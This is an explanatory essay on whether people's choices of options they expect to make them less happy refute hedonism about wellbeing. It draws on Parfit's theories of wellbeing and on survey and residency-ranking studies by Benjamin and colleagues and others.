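# Whether choosing against one's own happiness refutes hedonism about wellbeing

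## What is the argument that choosing less happiness refutes hedonism?

Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasant experience is in itself good for a person and only unpleasant experience is in itself bad for them. Epicurus held it, and so did the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Since hedonism is a claim about what makes anyone's life go well, it is natural to compare it with what people want from their lives. The comparison is awkward for hedonists because people sometimes make reversals, meaning that they choose one option while predicting that another would make them happier.

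Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked people to imagine two new jobs that were almost exactly alike. One paid $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours of sleep on a work night. The other paid $140,000, with unusual hours and about six hours of sleep. The economists asked which job would give the respondent a happier life as a whole, and also which job the respondent would choose. Suppose a worker answers that the first job would make them happier and that they would take the second. (Across the survey's scenarios most pairs of answers agreed, and a minority did not.)

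The worker may have made a mistake, because a large salary makes it hard to give other things due weight. They may be choosing for someone else's sake, such as a child whose education the money would pay for. Or they may want something other than happiness for themselves, and be right that having it would make their life go better. The choice counts against hedonism only in this last case.

### Three theories of what is good for a person

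In this debate, wellbeing means what is good in itself for a person, which is different from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but may or may not be good for the donor.

It is also different from usefulness. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, tests for mere usefulness by imagining that someone gets a thing without its usual effects. A person who wins the lottery and then loses every penny in a foolish investment has gained nothing by winning. The same goes for the $60,000 difference in pay between the two jobs. If the better-paid job offers anything that competes with happiness, it must be something the money or the work leads to, perhaps security or standing among one's peers, and we can test those in the same way.

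Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, and most philosophers still use his sorting.

A hedonist compares the jobs by the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience that each would bring. In Bentham's simple version, the balance depends on how intense the experiences are and how long they last. If the worker has forecast correctly, the $80,000 job is better for them, even though they would turn it down.

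A hedonist about wellbeing need not chase immediate bodily pleasure, as a "hedonist" in the everyday sense does. The handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) gives the example of someone who works long, miserable hours to pay for an early retirement of peaceful contemplation, a choice that a hedonist about wellbeing can fully approve of. So taking the tiring job in order to be happier at sixty would not be evidence against hedonism. The survey question already allows for this because it refers to "life as a whole".

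On a desire theory, a person's life goes well so far as they get what they want. What they want has to actually happen, and feeling satisfied is neither necessary nor enough. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest, and who does not get their wish by coming to believe they have. The worker wants the $140,000 job, so on the crudest desire theory that job is better for them. Most desire theorists hold a more careful view. Parfit thought it more plausible to look at what people want for their lives as a whole, and others ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. On these views, the tiring job is better for the worker if they would still want it when considering their whole life or knowing all the relevant facts.

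According to an objective-list theory, several things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Such a list doesn't by itself settle which job is better for the worker. The well-paid job might develop the worker's abilities, or it might leave them too tired to be a good parent, and the fact that they chose it doesn't determine which.

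The two rivals to hedonism treat choices differently. Desire theorists think something is good for a person because that person, with enough information, wants it. An objective-list theorist thinks people want friendship or knowledge because these things are already good, so a choice is at best fallible evidence of value.

### Motives, morality and wellbeing

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. Bentham combined this claim about motives with a claim about value, writing that pleasure and pain, our "two sovereign masters", show us what we ought to do and determine what we will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* separates the two, treating the claim about motives as an empirical thesis in psychology and the claim about value as a thesis in ethics.

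The worker's answers count against the psychological thesis, at least if it means that people always choose the option they expect to be most pleasant. A defender can fall back on unconscious desires for pleasure, which most versions of the thesis allow for alongside conscious ones, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Hedonism about wellbeing does not require psychological hedonism. It is a view about what is good for people, and people do not always do what is good for them. Sumner points out in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992) that Henry Sidgwick rejected psychological hedonism but kept the hedonistic theory of welfare. Crisp, in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), defends hedonism about wellbeing while allowing that people have goals other than pleasure.

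Anyone who takes reversals at face value does have to give up one old argument for hedonism, though, and find other support for the view. The argument is that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake, and only what people want for its own sake has value, so only pleasure has value.

Utilitarianism is a further step, the moral theory that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall. In Sumner's reconstruction, the classical utilitarians use three premises to conclude that pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end: individual welfare is the only thing desirable as an end, welfare consists in happiness, and happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Someone can accept the last two premises, and so hedonism about welfare, but reject the first because they think that justice or beauty matters even when nobody is better off for it. A utilitarian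 can also be a desire theorist about wellbeing. So a hedonist about wellbeing can admire the worker's choice, or even call it the right one, and need only deny that it was better for the worker.

### Why anyone is a hedonist

Hedonism is appealing largely because it gets so many cases right. Torture, depression and headaches feel bad and are bad for people, while good food and parties feel good and are good for them. The *Hedonism* chapter remarks that it is very hard to think of a time when your life was going badly and you felt great. According to hedonism, cars and numbers have no wellbeing because they have no experiences. Hedonism also explains why disputes over whether lobsters have any wellbeing so quickly become disputes over whether they are conscious.

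Many people are also drawn to the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it affects their experience. The same chapter describes a man whose brother has moved to Australia and cannot be contacted. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, learns he is dying of cancer and then hears that doctors can cure it. If the brother's fortunes are part of the man's wellbeing, the man's life has got better and worse several times that day without his noticing, which is hard to believe. But the experience requirement is so close to hedonism that the story may persuade only people who already leaned towards hedonism, as the chapter acknowledges.

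Another argument for hedonism starts from the question of why things are good. Explanations of why a holiday, a friendship or a medicine is good tend to end with enjoyment or relief from pain, and there seems to be nothing more to say about why enjoyment is good. Hedonists infer that pleasure explains the value of everything else. Their opponents can answer that the value of friendship needs no further explanation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges all the standard arguments for hedonism, including this one, to be problematic as they stand but perhaps repairable. That assessment is fair, and few rival theories have much better arguments behind them.

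### The argument from choice

Philosophers have mostly attacked hedonism with invented cases, above all the experience machine, a device that would supply any pleasant experiences its user liked. The worker's choice suggests a more ordinary line of attack. Written out, it has four premises, with "happiness" standing for pleasant experience:

1. People sometimes choose an option that they expect to give them less happiness than another option would.
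2. Some of these choices are not errors.
3. Some of the choices that are not errors are ones people make for their own sake, and not for the sake of others or out of duty.
4. What a person chooses in that way is good for them apart from any happiness it brings.

Therefore something other than happiness is in itself good for people, and hedonism about wellbeing is false.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and a single case is enough. The choice doesn't have to be the best one for the chooser on balance. Even if the worker is wrong to think that the bigger job is worth the lost sleep, hedonism is false so long as some of what they gained was good for them in its own right.

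The first three premises are about what people do and why, so surveys and experiments can provide evidence for or against them. The fourth is an inference from what someone chooses to what is good for them, which no amount of data about choices can establish.

People who think the worker has made a mistake deny premise 2, the claim that some of these choices are not errors. Benjamin and colleagues cite one possible explanation of the mistake, Christopher Hsee's theory of "lay rationalism". On this theory, people give too much weight to payoffs and other measurable features of an option, such as a salary, and too little to how it will feel. This could well be true of the choice between the two jobs.

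But the diagnosis needs independent support. Benjamin and colleagues observe that psychologists often equate welfare with experienced happiness, which makes it easy to treat any choice of less happiness as a mistake. Using this to answer the argument from choice assumes what is in dispute. Economists often assume instead that choices reveal preferences and that preferences define welfare, so they can accept premise 4 without further argument.

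A fairer test is whether the choice fails by the chooser's own standards, through a false belief, a bad forecast, inattention or weak self-control. The survey's design helps a little in applying this test. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to predict their happiness at the same time as they chose, so both answers rest on the same beliefs about the jobs. If the worker underestimates how bad six hours of sleep will be, that ought to tilt both answers towards the bigger salary, so it doesn't explain why the answers differ.

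On the moral or altruistic reading, the choice is sensible, but premise 3 is false because the chooser did not make it for their own sake. Heathwood imagines a student, Korva, who loves meat but gives it up because she has become convinced that factory farming makes eating it indefensible. She enjoys her meals less, her health suffers and she drifts from her friends. Heathwood concludes that this life is worse for Korva but morally better, and hedonists can agree.

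One of the survey scenarios has the same structure. A driver five minutes from a concert sees a truck hit a parked car and leave, and has to choose between going on to the concert and waiting to give the police a statement. Whether the scenario with the two jobs also has this structure depends on what the worker wants the money for.

Another scenario from Benjamin and colleagues is harder to explain as altruism. A painter can work in a style that will earn $40,000 a year and bring fame only after death, or in an equally enjoyable style that will earn $60,000 a year and have no lasting impact. A painter who picks posthumous fame seems to want it for themselves, although they won't be alive to enjoy it.

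Anyone who accepts all four premises must also accept that there are non-hedonic goods, meaning things other than pleasant experience that are good for a person in themselves. Some recent survey work tends toward the same conclusion. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Do People Want?* that theories of wellbeing may overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction and give too little weight to family wellbeing, financial security and health, which mattered most to their respondents.

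It would be hasty to infer a list of non-hedonic goods from these preferences. People may want their families to do well for their families' sake, so this preference is a doubtful example for premise 3. Financial security seems to be a means, as the lottery win did. Heathwood argues that even health is only a means: a man in a coma who will die in two days would be no worse off if one of his two perfect kidneys worked slightly less well. Even if people firmly prefer any of these things, inferring that it is good for them still requires premise 4.

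A hedonist can also resist premise 4 while granting that the choice was informed and personal. Heathwood holds that a life can be good by being meaningful, excellent or moral, and that this differs from being good for the person living it. Mastering chess or the jazz trombone may require sacrificing wellbeing. On this view, the worker who wants a distinguished career, or the painter who wants to matter to the history of art, might get a more impressive life that is worse for them. The hedonist's difficulty is explaining why an impressive life shouldn't count as a benefit to the person who wanted it for themselves.

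Hedonists can also explain why people would have such aims if only pleasure were good for them. People who consciously try to maximise their pleasure have trouble losing themselves in a book or a game, and so enjoy it less. This is called the paradox of hedonism. Those who believe that reading and playing are valuable in themselves will probably get more pleasure overall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in setting out the hedonist's defence. So we would expect people who are good at being happy to value other things, and sometimes to choose them even when that makes them less happy. This makes reversals less surprising, but it leaves open whether the people who make them are mistaken about what is good for them, since a belief that improves one's mood can also be true.

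The remaining reply is that the chooser never gave up any happiness, so the case does not satisfy premise 1. Sigmund Freud is the usual example. He had cancer of the jaw, and near the end of his life he supposedly refused painkillers because he feared they would cloud his thinking and stop his work. If that choice was prudent, finishing the work seems to have been good for him apart from the pleasure it gave. The *Hedonism* chapter answers on the hedonist's behalf that Freud probably took pleasure in knowing he could complete his work, and that we would think his refusal foolish if he had taken none.

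Parfit describes another answer, which he calls preference-hedonism. On this view, one experience is better than another if the person prefers it, so thinking in torment was a better state of mind for Freud than confused euphoria. Parfit advises against calling the preferred state more pleasant. If "more pleasant" just meant "preferred", nobody could choose the less pleasant of two experiences, and premise 1 would fail by definition for choices between experiences.

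The suggestion that Freud enjoyed his work enough to make up for the pain is more substantial, because it could turn out to be false. A similar claim is harder to make about the worker choosing between two jobs. Nobody asked Freud which choice would make him happier, but the worker has already compared the two lives as wholes, presumably including any satisfaction from the bigger job, and still expects to be happier in the other one.

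## How often do people choose what they expect to make them less happy?

One good case is enough for the argument from choice, but it still matters how common reversals are. Rare, scattered reversals could just be careless answers, while a regular pattern would need another explanation and might show what people want when they give up happiness.

### Why the surveys ask for predictions

Suppose a couple buy a big house an hour from work, expecting to love it, but the commute makes them miserable. They would have been happier in the flat they turned down. But they chose the house because they thought it would make them happier, so their choice is no evidence that they wanted anything else. Now suppose a lawyer takes a demanding job that she expects to make her less happy. Even if the job turns out to make her happier, she can't have taken it for that reason.

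If we compared choices with how people later felt, we would count the couple and miss the lawyer. To learn what people are trying to get, we have to compare their choices with their predictions at the time, as Benjamin and colleagues did in their 2012 survey and their 2014 study of medical students. The 2014 paper, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, points out that researchers often attribute to misprediction the whole gap between what people choose and what makes them happy. If people also choose against their own predictions, misprediction can't explain all of it.

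### Thirteen imagined choices

The 2012 survey covered 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each person considered between one and ten of 13 scenarios, one of which was the choice between the $80,000 job and the $140,000 job. To make some scenarios realistic, the economists asked other students about their most important recent decisions and used the common answers, such as whether to follow a passion or a more practical career. They also added a choice between a free apple and a free orange to check the method, because it is hard to see what could matter in that choice except enjoyment.

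On average, choice and predicted happiness agreed 83% of the time. The table shows how the Cornell students' reversals were distributed. It excludes students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Chose | Expected to be happier with | Share | Share doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| a practical career | following their interests | 35% | 3% |
| the job with more pay | the job with more sleep | 23% | 1% |
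| a highly selective college | a more social college | 22% | 3% |
| a higher income | a lasting legacy | 17% | 8% |
| socialising | sleep and schoolwork | 17% | 6% |
| a birthday | a concert | 15% | 7% |
| more money | more time | 14% | 5% |
| a higher income | a higher income relative to others | 14% | 2% |
| saving the airfare | going home for Thanksgiving | 12% | 5% |
| an orange | an apple | 3% | 2% |

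Careless answering would be unlikely to produce a split of 23% to 1%, as in the scenario with the two jobs. Among the Denver patients, the happiness answers were closer to an even split than the choices in some scenarios and further from it in others. If the happiness answers were noisier because happiness is harder to judge than choice, they would tend to be closer to an even split throughout.

People least often chose the option they expected to make them less happy when choosing between fruits (5%), and most often when choosing between interest and career (38%). We would expect this if people care about things besides happiness, because a career affects many more parts of life than a piece of fruit does.

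The reversals also tended to favour money. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This gives little support to the idea that reversals reveal noble aims. The painter who gives up income for posthumous fame is a good philosophical example, but such people are unusual. In the scenarios about legacy and income, 8% of the students and 2% of the Denver patients chose the legacy while expecting to be happier with the income. More people chose the income while expecting to be happier with the legacy.

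The case of the driver who sees a truck hit a parked car is even more surprising. Most of the Denver patients (65%) would wait for the police and expected to be happier for it. Only 7% would wait despite expecting to be less happy, while 12% would go to the concert despite expecting that waiting would make them happier.

The rate of reversal varied between samples, even on the same question. On the question about the two jobs, reversals made up 24% of answers among the students, 13% among the Denver patients and 8% in the telephone survey. The economists suspect that some people on the phone gave the same answer twice as a shortcut. Asking both questions can also make answers differ more, if people assume that two questions call for different answers. When the economists asked some people only about choice and others only about happiness, the average gap between the two sets of answers was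 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when everyone answered both. Asking everyone both questions may therefore account for about a third of the 10.8-point gap.

The figures are too low in another respect, because someone who wouldn't give up happiness for an extra $20,000 a year might do so for $60,000. The economists offered some of the Denver patients the choice between legacy and income at three different incomes. Among patients who favoured the income more as it rose, an average of 12% reversed at any given level, but 22% reversed at one or more levels. Across all the scenarios, most people reversed at least once, though very few did so in half of their scenarios.

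### What else predicts the choice

The Cornell students also said which option would be better for 11 other aspects of their lives, such as health, social life and sense of purpose. Benjamin and colleagues used these answers to estimate how choice varies with each aspect when the others stay fixed.

Happiness had by far the largest weight. Each one-point rise in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The weight was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and for family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios, and adding the 11 other aspects raised this only to 41%.

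The economists surveyed 230 of the students twice and used the repeated answers to correct for noise. Without that correction, a hedonist could argue that the students' ratings measured expected happiness only roughly, and that the weights on purpose and status reflected happiness the ratings missed. With the correction, the weight on happiness rose to 0.59, but the other weights did not shrink. Purpose came to 0.13, control and family happiness to 0.11 each, and status to 0.07.

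The weights differ widely between the scenarios behind these averages. When students chose between interest and career, their own happiness had a weight of only 0.27, compared with 0.21 for their family's happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status. So a student who gives up a passion for a practical career may be thinking partly of their parents, which would make the choice a doubtful example for premise 3, the claim that some of these choices are for the chooser's own sake.

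### Medical students ranking real jobs

All of these people were imagining what they would do. Benjamin and colleagues also studied a real decision. Final-year medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they would like to do their residency, a training period of three to seven years. A central system matches students to programmes using these rankings and the programmes' own rankings of students. The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools, typically 11 days after they had submitted their rankings and before they learned the result.

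The students rated each of their top four programmes for how happy they would feel there on a typical day, and also for nine features such as prestige and location. The economists then estimated how much each feature counted towards a programme's place in the student's actual ranking, and how much it counted towards the programme's place when ordered by predicted happiness. These are the features with the clearest differences:

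| Feature of the programme | Weight in choice | Weight in predicted happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Life seeming worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Desirability for a partner | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Desirability of location | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 |

If two programmes differ only in prestige, by 20 points out of 100, a weight of 2.5 on prestige implies a 62% chance that a student ranks the more prestigious one higher, because e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) is about 0.62. A weight of zero means that the student is equally likely to expect to be happier at either programme.

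Students were apparently willing to give up some happiness for prestige, their careers, their location and their partners. The weight they gave their partners' wishes may well reflect concern for the partner, but prestige is harder to explain that way. The sense of a worthwhile life also counted for more in their predictions of happiness than in their choices. If people gave up happiness mainly for meaning, we would expect the opposite.

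A hedonist can reply that a residency is an investment, and that a happy career might make up for a few unhappy years. The economists therefore asked students to predict their happiness in later periods too, including retirement. They combined the predictions in whatever proportions best matched the students' choices, which gave the investment explanation the best chance of fitting those choices. Prestige still had a weight of only 0.3 in the combined measure. Career prospects, where we would most expect delayed happiness to matter, had a weight of 1.2, compared with 3.2 in the students' choices.

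The students' rankings are much better evidence than choices in an imagined scenario. The students had months to think and plenty of advice, and a lot depended on the outcome. Their classmates and the programmes couldn't see their rankings, and the matching system gave them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. If students overstated how happy they would be at the programmes they had just ranked highest, the gap between choice and predicted happiness would look smaller than it was.

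However, only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, and 17% of those in the sample said their submitted ranking was not their true order of preference, often because of family or location. Leaving out that 17% did not change the conclusions. The weights also don't show how many students put first a programme they expected to make them less happy. When the economists compared programmes two at a time, the one a student ranked higher was often the one they expected to make them happier, much as in the earlier survey.

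### Trading happiness against other goods

In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US to trade levels of happiness against levels of income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to everything on the list except health.

People who differed from the average matter just as much to the argument from choice. According to LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary of the study, richer people generally preferred money to happiness. The researchers speculate that people disappointed by wealth find it easier to play down happiness than to question the goal of getting rich. It may also be that people who care more about money end up with more of it.

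Health, which mattered to people about as much as happiness, is an exception. If health were only a means to happiness, as Heathwood argues, it should stop mattering once the amount of happiness is fixed. But people may not have believed the stated amounts of happiness, or may have assumed that a healthier life would be longer and so contain more happiness.

A later study also makes it harder to treat the choices as insights into what is valuable. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones, so people seem partly to favour what they already have.

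*What Do People Want?* covers far more goods. Benjamin and colleagues reduced a list of over 2,000 aspects of wellbeing to 126. They asked people to rate their current level of an aspect from 0 to 100, then choose between small changes, such as a few more points on one aspect or on another, with everything else staying the same.

The first version of Benjamin and colleagues' study, from May 2025, drew on 3,358 people and over a million choices. The latest revision uses 896 people and over half a million choices. Family, money and health still come first, but the economists describe happiness, life satisfaction and meaning as important too, and they no longer suggest in their abstract that theories of wellbeing may overemphasize happiness.

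These results concern what people would like a little more of, which depends on what they already have. Someone who is fairly happy but deep in debt could sensibly put financial security first, yet be unwilling to accept a miserable life to get it. The instruction to keep everything else the same is also hard to follow. Most parents would find it hard to imagine their children becoming healthier without imagining that they themselves would become happier.

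### Do nearly 90% of people maximise their wellbeing?

In *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being–and Fail?*, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) infer that close to 90% of people seek to maximise their subjective wellbeing, which surveys measure by asking people to rate their happiness, their feelings or their satisfaction with life.

Their reasoning starts from an analogy with shopping. A shopper can always spend more on food by spending less on other things. In the same way, if happiness is only one of the things you care about, you should find it easy to think of ways to be happier by giving up some of the others. If you can't think of any, you are probably already maximising happiness.

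The two economists surveyed 2,632 Americans online in 2014. Each person rated their wellbeing, then said whether they could think of changes they could make now that would raise the rating. The economists asked again, listing areas of life such as health and work. Those who had thought of changes said whether any would be easy to make and, if so, why they hadn't made them.

About 37% of the sample could think of a feasible change. This group was made up of 25% of the sample who had wanted to make the change but until recently could not, and 12% who said that other goals were more important. Fleurbaey and Schwandt count only the 12% as not seeking to maximise their wellbeing, so they put the share who do seek to maximise it at close to 90%.

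They acknowledge that this is an upper bound. Some people may lack the imagination to think of a change, and others may have aims that happen to lead to the same choices as maximising happiness would. The 25% also includes people who hadn't cared enough to make the change, and the 9.5% of the whole sample who didn't know why they hadn't made it. It isn't obvious that either group was trying to maximise anything. About a third of the people who saw an easy way to be happier were passing it up for the sake of something else.

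Fleurbaey and Schwandt's result is easier to reconcile with the other surveys because they asked a different question. Benjamin and colleagues gave everyone a trade-off and counted the answers, whereas Fleurbaey and Schwandt asked people whether they could improve their lives as they stood. Suppose the worker took the $140,000 job ten years ago, and has since acquired a mortgage and lost touch with anyone who might offer the quieter job. They may now have no easy way to be happier, so Fleurbaey and Schwandt would count them as a maximiser even though they knowingly chose the less happy life.

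Fleurbaey and Schwandt respond to this problem that someone with other goals would keep making smaller sacrifices for them every day, such as putting in extra effort at work, and that these should show up in the survey. That seems partly right, but people could easily overlook such habits when asked to think of changes to their lives.

The goals that the 12% described are a more serious problem for the argument from choice. Of these goals, 37% concerned family or a partner, about 19% work, and about 19% money. The economists interpret most of them as concern for relatives or for the person's own future wellbeing. Around 16% of people under 40 put other goals first, compared with 6 to 8% of those over 60, which fits this interpretation because older people have less future to invest in. If the economists are right, few of these people were giving up lifetime happiness for their own sake.

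### How far to trust the answers

Apart from the residency rankings, the evidence of people giving up happiness comes from imagined choices or from people's accounts of their own lives. Someone who picks the $140,000 job in a survey might reconsider once they had to get up at four in the morning. The residency rankings make it unlikely that the gap between choice and predicted happiness appears only in hypothetical choices, but they don't show how large it is in other decisions.

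People may also give answers that make them look good, such as saying that they put their family first. Benjamin and colleagues' *What Do People Want?* therefore gives a range of estimates, from ones that take the answers at face value to ones that probably correct too much. With status, people may instead understate how much they care. In the first version of that study, participants placed signs of status near the bottom of the list, yet the medical students gave prestige a lot of weight when ranking real programmes.

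The reversals in favour of money are harder to attribute to vanity, since few people want to look greedy. But people may have misreported which option they expected to make them happier. Those who have often heard that money doesn't buy happiness may repeat it in a survey without quite believing it. Some who said they would be happier with more sleep may have expected to be happier with the money, in which case their choice was not a reversal.

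Nearly all the people in these studies were American, apart from the British members of Adler and colleagues' samples. The highest rates of reversal came from Cornell students, who had recently worked hard to get into a selective university and may have been unusually willing to put a career ahead of happiness.

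## Which kind of happiness do people give up?

Most of the surveys asked people how happy or satisfied they would be, either in general or during some period. Hedonism is specifically about the pleasant and unpleasant experience in a whole life. Someone can therefore give up happiness as the surveys measure it without giving up any in the hedonist's sense.

### Adding up happiness over a life

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out how to measure happiness in roughly the way Bentham had in mind. They start with how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at each moment. People can report this as they go along. In one study that the paper describes, patients having a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every 60 seconds. The total is the area under the curve of such ratings:

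total happiness = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the rating at time t, with zero for an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and T is the length of the period. If the rating stays the same for years at a time, we can multiply each rating by the number of years it lasts and add the results.

Overall ratings given afterwards are easier to collect, but they don't reflect the total of what people felt during the experience. The colonoscopies averaged 23 minutes and varied a lot in length, yet patients' later ratings of the procedure had almost no correlation (0.03) with how long it took.

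Suppose a trainee surgeon is choosing between two hospitals. At the first, she expects five hard years with her happiness at 5 out of 10, then thirty years at 7 in work she loves. At the second, she expects five easy years at 7, then thirty duller years at 6. Her expected total happiness is 5 × 5 + 30 × 7 = 235 at the first hospital and 5 × 7 + 30 × 6 = 215 at the second. If she picks the first, a survey about her training years will show that she gave up happiness, but she expects more of it overall, so her choice is not evidence against hedonism.

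The formula follows from three assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch to a life doesn't change its total, and making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total. The third assumption is that the steps on the scale are equal, so that raising two lives by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which has the higher total.

If the steps are not equal, Kahneman and colleagues need a different third assumption, separability, which is the assumption that replacing one stretch of a life with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. The total is then ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt, where v converts each rating into its real value. The first hospital still gives the surgeon more happiness except in the extreme case where the step from 5 to 6 is worth over five times as much as the step from 6 to 7.

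The neutral point matters more, at least when lives differ in length. Thirty years at 7 come to 210 and forty years at 6 come to 240, so the longer life seems better. But if 5 is the neutral point, we should subtract 5 from each rating, and the totals become 60 and 40. (The surgeon's two lives are equally long, so the gap of 20 stays the same wherever the neutral point is.)

The formula is also neutral about time. A life that goes from misery to joy has the same total as a life with the same moments in reverse order, which many people find hard to accept. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev 2023) raises philosophical problems for both separability and time neutrality. Kahneman and colleagues defend separability by applying it to feelings rather than activities. A strenuous afternoon walk may be less enjoyable after a morning of tennis, but the ratings during the walk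 will already reflect that. They defend time neutrality by arguing that we don't evaluate a total from any particular date, so we have no reason to favour what comes sooner.

None of this commits them to hedonism, because they say their analysis applies only where someone has already judged that experience is what counts. They do offer the hedonist a clearer version of premise 1, the claim that people sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy. In this version, the person must expect the choice to lower their total happiness.

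Even someone who makes a choice like that may not be pursuing any good other than happiness. If the surgeon picks the second hospital, she gives up 20 points of lifetime happiness, but she may do so only because she wants to be happy sooner.

### Which answers come closest to people's choices?

Almost nobody has the data that the formula needs. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people write down at the end of the day what they did and how they felt. Economists have not used it widely, possibly because large surveys don't collect such data and because economists mostly study things that change slowly, such as income. They tend to rely on single questions about happiness or life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going.

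How well predicted happiness explains people's choices depends on how the question is worded. In their 2012 survey, Benjamin and colleagues asked each of three groups of Denver patients a different question about the imagined choices: which option would make them more satisfied with life, which would give them a happier life as a whole, or which would make them feel happier during a typical week. Predicted life satisfaction explained 65% of the variation in choices, a happier life as a whole 59%, and felt happiness 55%. The difference between life satisfaction and felt happiness is probably not due to chance, but 59% is too close to the other two figures to distinguish it from either.

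Reversals followed a similar pattern, making up 11% of answers with the question about satisfaction and 17% with each question about happiness. So about a third of the apparent sacrifices of happiness disappear when people predict their satisfaction instead.

The medical students who ranked hospital programmes answered similar questions. They also placed the life they would have at each programme on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best possible. Benjamin and colleagues compared the programmes in pairs, leaving out ties. The programme a student had ranked higher also had the better prediction in 80% of cases for the ladder, 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness on a typical day. For stress and anxiety, the figures were 54% and 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, which is some evidence against the view that the students were mainly trying to avoid unpleasant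 experience.

A broad question may prompt people to think about their whole future, while a question about feelings keeps them focused on the present. This might be why the ladder, which doesn't mention any period, matched the students' choices better than the question about happiness did. But the question about life satisfaction also matched them better, even though it covered the residency, just as the happiness question did.

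The Cornell students' answers also count against this explanation. Some predicted their happiness with life as a whole, and others predicted their happiness in the few minutes after choosing. The two predictions explained almost the same share of the variation in choices, 39% and 37%. This similarity is a reason to doubt that people asked about "life as a whole" add up their happiness over a lifetime.

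### Would happiness later in life make up the difference?

Benjamin and colleagues came closest to testing the surgeon's kind of reasoning when they fitted a combined measure of happiness over time to the medical students' rankings. The measure covers four periods that together make up the rest of a student's life.

| Period | Rough length | Weight in the index | Pairs of programmes with equal predicted happiness |
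|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | 5 years | 4.5 | 27% |
| First ten years of career | 10 years | 4.6 | 53% |
| Rest of career | 23 years | 2.1 | 56% |
| Retirement | 15 years | 1.2 | 64% |

The index differs from the total that Kahneman and colleagues describe. In a time-neutral sum, retirement would count three times as much as the residency because it lasts three times as long, but in the index it counts about a quarter as much. The weights roughly match those of someone who values each year's happiness 9% less than the previous year's. At that rate, happiness thirty years away counts for about 6% of its full value.

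Discounting this steep would reverse the surgeon's comparison. Her first life would come to about 60.6 and her second, with its easy years of training, to about 62.2. If the students were this impatient, some of them could have given up some lifetime happiness to be happier early on.

The four-period index still accounted for only 17% of the variation in their rankings. Another index, built from happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder, accounted for 32% on the same comparisons. Excluding ties, the four-period index predicted the preferred programme 69% of the time, slightly less often than happiness during the residency alone.

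The last column of the table suggests why adding up the years didn't help more. In over half of the comparisons, the students expected to be equally happy at either programme in each of the later periods. A student who accepts a less happy residency and expects no difference afterwards isn't, like the surgeon, giving up happiness now to have more later.

A hedonist could object that nobody can predict their happiness in retirement to within a few points, so the ties may just mean "I don't know". If so, the ties are weak evidence of how happy the students will be. But premise 1 is about what people expect, and someone with no idea which programme will make them happier at seventy can hardly have chosen one for that reason.

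Different weights wouldn't make the explanation work either. Benjamin and colleagues chose the weights to fit the rankings, so a time-neutral sum of the same predictions would fit them no better. Later happiness may still explain particular students' choices, or better questions might find more of it.

### What do people have in mind when they say they are happy?

These comparisons assume that people answering a question about their happiness are thinking about their own happiness over the period in the question. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) checked this assumption in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* In 2014 they asked each of 3,040 Americans one of eight questions about their wellbeing, including standard ones about happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder. Respondents then used sliders to show how much weight they had given to different parts of life, periods of time and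 groups of people.

For the three standard questions, respondents gave the most weight to the present moment and the present day. But the average weight for every period listed, from "right this moment" to their entire life, was above the middle of the scale. Individuals differed greatly. One respondent gave full weight to the present moment and the present day and none to any other period, while another counted only their entire life, including the future they expected.

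Many people also considered their families when they answered. Even on the happiness question, "how happy would you say you are?", 75% gave at least some weight to the situation of a larger group. Those who then said whose situation they had considered put themselves first and their immediate family a clear second.

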